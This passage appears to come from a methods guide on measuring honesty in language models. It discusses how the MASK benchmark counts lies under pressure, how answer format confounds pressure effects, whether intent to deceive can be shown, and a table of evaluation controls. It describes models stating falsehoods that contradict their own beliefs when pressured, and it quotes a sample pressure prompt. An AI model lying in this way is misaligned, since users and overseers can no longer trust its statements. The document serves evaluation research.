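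Leaving out unstable beliefs can also bias comparisons between models. Suppose one model has a stable belief in 90% of cases and lies in 40% of those, while another has a stable belief in 60% of cases and lies in 50% of those. The first lies in 36% of all cases and the second in 30%, so the second appears more honest even though it contradicts its stable beliefs more often. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, which could explain part of their finding that larger models were less honest. Dividing the number of lies by the number of stable beliefs, as they do in some of their analyses, avoids this bias.

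The neutral and pressured prompts may still require different answer formats. In a MASK example that Hollinsworth and colleagues reproduce, the model plays an Apple customer service representative, and a customer asks about forced labor and adds, "Answer yes or no. Literally say nothing else." This instruction rules out the qualified answer that a model might otherwise give.

Devbunova's design can separate the two effects. Suppose a model makes false statements at these rates:

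| | Plain answer | Press statement |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2% | 12% |
| Pressure | 30% | 45% |

The rate rises from 2% for plain answers without pressure to 45% for press statements under pressure, a difference of 43 points. Pressure adds 28 points to plain answers and 33 to press statements, an average of 30.5, and the format adds the other 12.5. A researcher who tested only the 2% and 45% conditions would attribute all 43 points to pressure.

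Even this design can't show that the model intended to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model may treat a pressure prompt as role-play, or that the prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its statement under pressure would be honest. Ren and colleagues try to avoid changing the model's beliefs by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

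Another check is to ask the model, after its pressured reply, whether that reply was honest. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o this, its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. That supports the labels, though the model may sometimes have stayed in character.

### Choosing a control

| Control | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing format with the property | A score reflects the format instead of the property | Other differences between groups, such as their sources |
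| Holding back whole sources | A probe recognizes the data set | Features that all the sources of one kind share |
| Averaging over wordings | One wording happens to help or hurt a model | Bias common to all the wordings |
| Using each answer's best paraphrase | A listed answer has an awkward wording | Competition among the wordings of an answer |
| Shuffling or rotating options | The answer key favors certain letters | The letter preference itself, and clues in the content |
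| Fixing the answer format | Replies have different layouts or are hard to read | Changes in behavior caused by the instruction or examples |
| Batch calibration | A prompt pushes a model toward one label | Errors when the correct labels are unbalanced |
| Voting over formats | Small layout changes alter the answer | Disagreement that the winning answer conceals |
| Asking neutral questions before applying pressure | A test counts an unstable answer as a lie | Differences in layout between the neutral and pressured prompts |
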